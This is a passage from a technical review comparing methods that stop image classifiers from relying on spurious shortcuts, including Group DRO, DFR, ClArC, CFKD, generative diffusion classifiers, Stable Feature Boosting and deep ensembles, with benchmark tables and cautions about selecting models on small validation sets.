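| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
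| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
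| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average-group accuracy on six of the nine versions. Its worst result was on asymmetric Camelyon17, where the average stayed the same and worst-group accuracy fell by about 6 points. The altered tissue images looked plausible, and the researchers could not find the cause of the drop. Only Group DRO and the ClArC projection raised average-group accuracy on every version.

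CFKD had an advantage in this comparison because its "expert" was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods didn't have. Bender is also the lead author of the original CFKD paper, so the study isn't an independent test of that method.

This study tested DFR and Group DRO under unfavourable conditions. DFR had no new images for refitting, so it used 32 training images, 8 from each group. The network had usually memorised all of them, so their loss was too small to change the last layer much. DFR did better on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network had misclassified almost a fifth of them. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it was used to correct one that had already memorised most of the training sets. These results therefore don't contradict the high published accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA.

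### Inferred group labels

Delzer and Bender then replaced the true group labels with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. On four of the nine versions, including both versions of CelebA Blond, they couldn't obtain usable labels. These are the results for the other five, again with the average group first and the worst group second:

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | ClArC projection | ClArC penalty |
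|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

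Most scores fell, and on Follicles the ClArC penalty made the network worse than it was before correction. CFKD's results stayed the same because it doesn't use group labels.

The inferred labels were least reliable for the conflicting groups, where they matter most. For symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one conflicting group, but only 20% of them belonged there. Other signals also interfered with the labelling. SpRAy grouped Camelyon17 images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and CelebA Blond images by background colour.

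Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers usually outlined the clusters by hand. They already knew which signal to look for, so someone searching for an unknown signal would probably get worse labels.

### Choosing a model with two conflicting validation images

Most of these methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the layer to correct. The developer normally tries many combinations and keeps the one with the highest average-group accuracy on the validation set. If a group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one of those images can change the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

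If the validation set has only two images from a conflicting group, a large search is likely to find a classifier that gets both right by luck. A classifier that gets 30% of the group right has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If 20 such classifiers made independent errors, the chance that at least one of them got both right would be 85%.

Delzer and Bender found several cases where validation accuracy was misleading:

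- On asymmetric CelebA Blond, the ClArC projection had the highest validation accuracy at layer 1 but the highest test accuracy at layer 6.
- On Follicles with true labels, the chosen projection had a test accuracy of 76.6%. Calculating the signal direction differently, with all other settings the same, would have given 81.1%.
- On symmetric CelebA Smiling with inferred labels, the chosen ClArC penalty reached only 57.0%. Another of the 20 settings with the highest validation accuracy did about as well as the best network with true labels.

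Chance can also produce an apparent improvement. On symmetric Squares, the ClArC penalty scored 7 points higher with the inferred labels than with the true labels, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. Group DRO and DFR were probably less vulnerable to this problem because they have few settings to search. When conflicting images are this scarce, a developer should collect more of them for validation before searching over many settings.

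Choosing a model is even harder without any group labels, because a model can score well on ordinary validation images by using the shortcut. The uncorrected network for symmetric Squares scored 97.5% on validation images but 51.1% on a balanced test. CFKD offers an alternative measure, feedback accuracy, which is the fraction of altered images that the expert agrees have changed class. It rises as the classifier's decisions get closer to the expert's.

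Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, chose all settings by class-balanced accuracy on validation images from the training distribution. Just Train Twice then had a worst-group accuracy of 32.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training, and 42.1% on CelebA, compared with 50.5%. All the networks were trained from scratch, which probably explains the low scores on Waterbirds. Even so, Just Train Twice had no clear advantage over ordinary training, so its published success seems to depend partly on validation images with group labels.

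### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers learn the posterior $p(y \mid x)$ directly. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of images in each class, and then applies Bayes' rule by choosing the label with the highest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. For images, Li and colleagues use a diffusion model that receives the class as an extra input. They add noise to the image and have the model predict that noise once for each class. The class with the smallest average error wins, because

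$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t}\big[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon\|^2\big] + \text{constant},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $x_t$ is the noisy image at noise level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of the noise.

A generative classifier should use more features because it has to model the whole image. Even if the background is enough to identify a bird's class, the model still has to predict what the bird looks like, which should protect it from gradient starvation. Li and colleagues compared the gradients of generative and ordinary classifiers on a dataset of online comments. On examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, the ordinary classifier's gradients soon shrank almost to zero, while the generative classifier's stayed about the same size throughout training.

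The table compares the methods on images. FMoW contains satellite photographs, and its test uses photographs from different years and reports the worst region.

| Test | Ordinary training | Class-balanced training | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, same distribution | 88.8% | 90.8% | 96.8% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, same distribution | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
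| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17, same hospitals | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW, same distribution | 51.1% | 39.3% | 62.8% |
| FMoW, worst region | 27.5% | 26.1% | 35.8% |

The improvements on Waterbirds and Camelyon17 are large, but on CelebA, balancing the classes gave almost the same worst-group accuracy and did better on the original distribution. The generative classifier also lost about 11 points of same-distribution accuracy on the online comments. The image model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest ordinary network, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds.

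A generative classifier relies more on features that match the label consistently, whether or not they are core content. Li and colleagues showed this with simple linear classifiers on synthetic data, where the signal matched the label 90% of the time. When the content varied little within each class, the generative classifier made almost no use of the signal after 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. When they made the content four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression, both on the original distribution and after the signal changed.

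More generally, Bayes' rule turns a perfect model of $p(x \mid y)$ into the posterior of the training distribution, which includes the evidence from the signal. In the patch example at $\rho = 0.95$, a perfect generative classifier would therefore get only 55.3% of conflicting images right. Generative classification can improve how a network learns from limited data, but it doesn't change which rule is best for the training distribution.

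Using these classifiers also takes a lot of compute, because the diffusion model has to process each image many times for every class. Li and colleagues consider this amount of compute impractical at present.

### Relearning the signal in each new setting

Ignoring a signal can waste information if it is still predictive but has changed its meaning. Stable Feature Boosting, the method that *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes, relearns the signal's meaning from unlabeled images in each new setting:

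1. Using data from several settings, train a classifier on features whose relation to the label stays the same, and separate out the features whose relation varies.
2. In a new setting, use the stable classifier's probabilities to give every image a provisional label.
3. Train a second classifier to predict the provisional labels from the signal.
4. Correct its probabilities for errors in the provisional labels.
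5. Add the evidence from content and signal with the log-odds rule.

If $\hat Y$ is the provisional label, and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the fractions of correct provisional labels in classes 0 and 1, the correction is

$$P(Y=1 \mid S) = \frac{P(\hat Y=1 \mid S) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose the shape of a digit gives the right label 75% of the time in two balanced classes. If the method draws each provisional label at random, choosing the label the shape indicates with probability 75% and the other with probability 25%, the provisional label is right with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. In the new setting, only 10% of red digits belong to class 1, so a red digit gets provisional label 1 with probability $0.1 \times 0.625 + 0.9 \times 0.375 = 0.4$. The correction gives $(0.4 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.1$, the true value. The method can therefore learn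 accurately how colour relates to the label in the new setting, even though 37.5% of the provisional labels are wrong.

Learning from provisional labels works if content and signal are independent given the label, because errors in the provisional labels then don't depend on the signal within each class. The paper uses an example to show why some such condition is necessary. Let the stable feature $C$ and the signal $S$ be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1. One process sets $Y = C \times S$, and another sets $Y = C \times (1-S)$. Both have the same relation between $C$ and $Y$ and produce the same unlabeled images, but the signal has opposite meanings. No method could tell the two processes apart without labels or further assumptions.

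The stable feature must also predict the label better than chance in the new setting, and the stable classifier's probabilities must be accurate. In a synthetic test where the signal had reversed, adaptation raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.2%, close to the ceiling of 90%. In another synthetic test, which violated the independence condition, it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, the gains were 2 to 3 points. On Camelyon17, the method did about as well as the alternatives.

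### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks that start from different random weights. It requires no information about the signal. Hidayat's bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), tested ensembles on handwritten digits in front of small photographs. Each digit class had its own set of $N$ backgrounds, so the background alone was enough to predict the label in training. In the main test, the same backgrounds appeared behind digits from other classes.

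Using eight small networks instead of one helped most at an intermediate number of backgrounds. At $N = 8$, it raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%, a gain of 17.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8), and lowered the share of predictions that matched the background's class from 26.9% to 16.3%. At $N = 4$, the gain was less than 5 points because the networks relied heavily on the backgrounds. At $N = 32$ or more, a single network already scored above 91%, probably because so many backgrounds are harder to memorise than the shapes of ten digits.

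These gains depended on squared-error loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the largest gain was 5.3 points. At $N = 16$, a single larger network also scored 25.4 points higher than an ensemble of two smaller ones with about the same total number of parameters. Hidayat didn't test real photographs with natural signals, so the result is not yet a reason to rely on ensembles in practice.

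### Matching the method to the available information

| Method | Information needed | Main failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for training and validation images | The network memorises small groups | Strong on standard benchmarks. Modest but consistent average gains in Delzer and Bender |
| DFR | A balanced set of new images with group labels | Little effect if the network has memorised the refitting images | Strong with new images. Weak with 8 reused images per group |
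| Just Train Twice | Group labels for validation images | Little or no benefit without those labels | Good published results, but no clear advantage in Li and colleagues |
| ProME | Group labels for validation images | Depends on refitting with enough conflicting images | High accuracy on two image benchmarks, mostly from refitting the last layer |
| ClArC projection | Signal labels for a sample of images | Removes content that overlaps with the signal | Average gains on all nine versions in Delzer and Bender |
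| ClArC penalty | Signal labels for a sample of images | Very sensitive to settings | Second-best mean in Delzer and Bender, with unstable results |
| CFKD | An expert and a good image generator | Hard to diagnose when the altered images don't help | Best on six of nine versions, but with a network as the expert |
| Generative classifier | Class labels only | Unreliable content, and high cost for each prediction | Large gains on Waterbirds and Camelyon17, almost none over class balancing on CelebA |
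| Stable Feature Boosting | Data from several settings and unlabeled images from the new one | Content and signal are dependent within a class | Near the ceiling on synthetic data, small gains on PACS |
| Deep ensemble | Class labels only | All the networks follow the same strong signal | One synthetic dataset, with much smaller gains under the usual loss |
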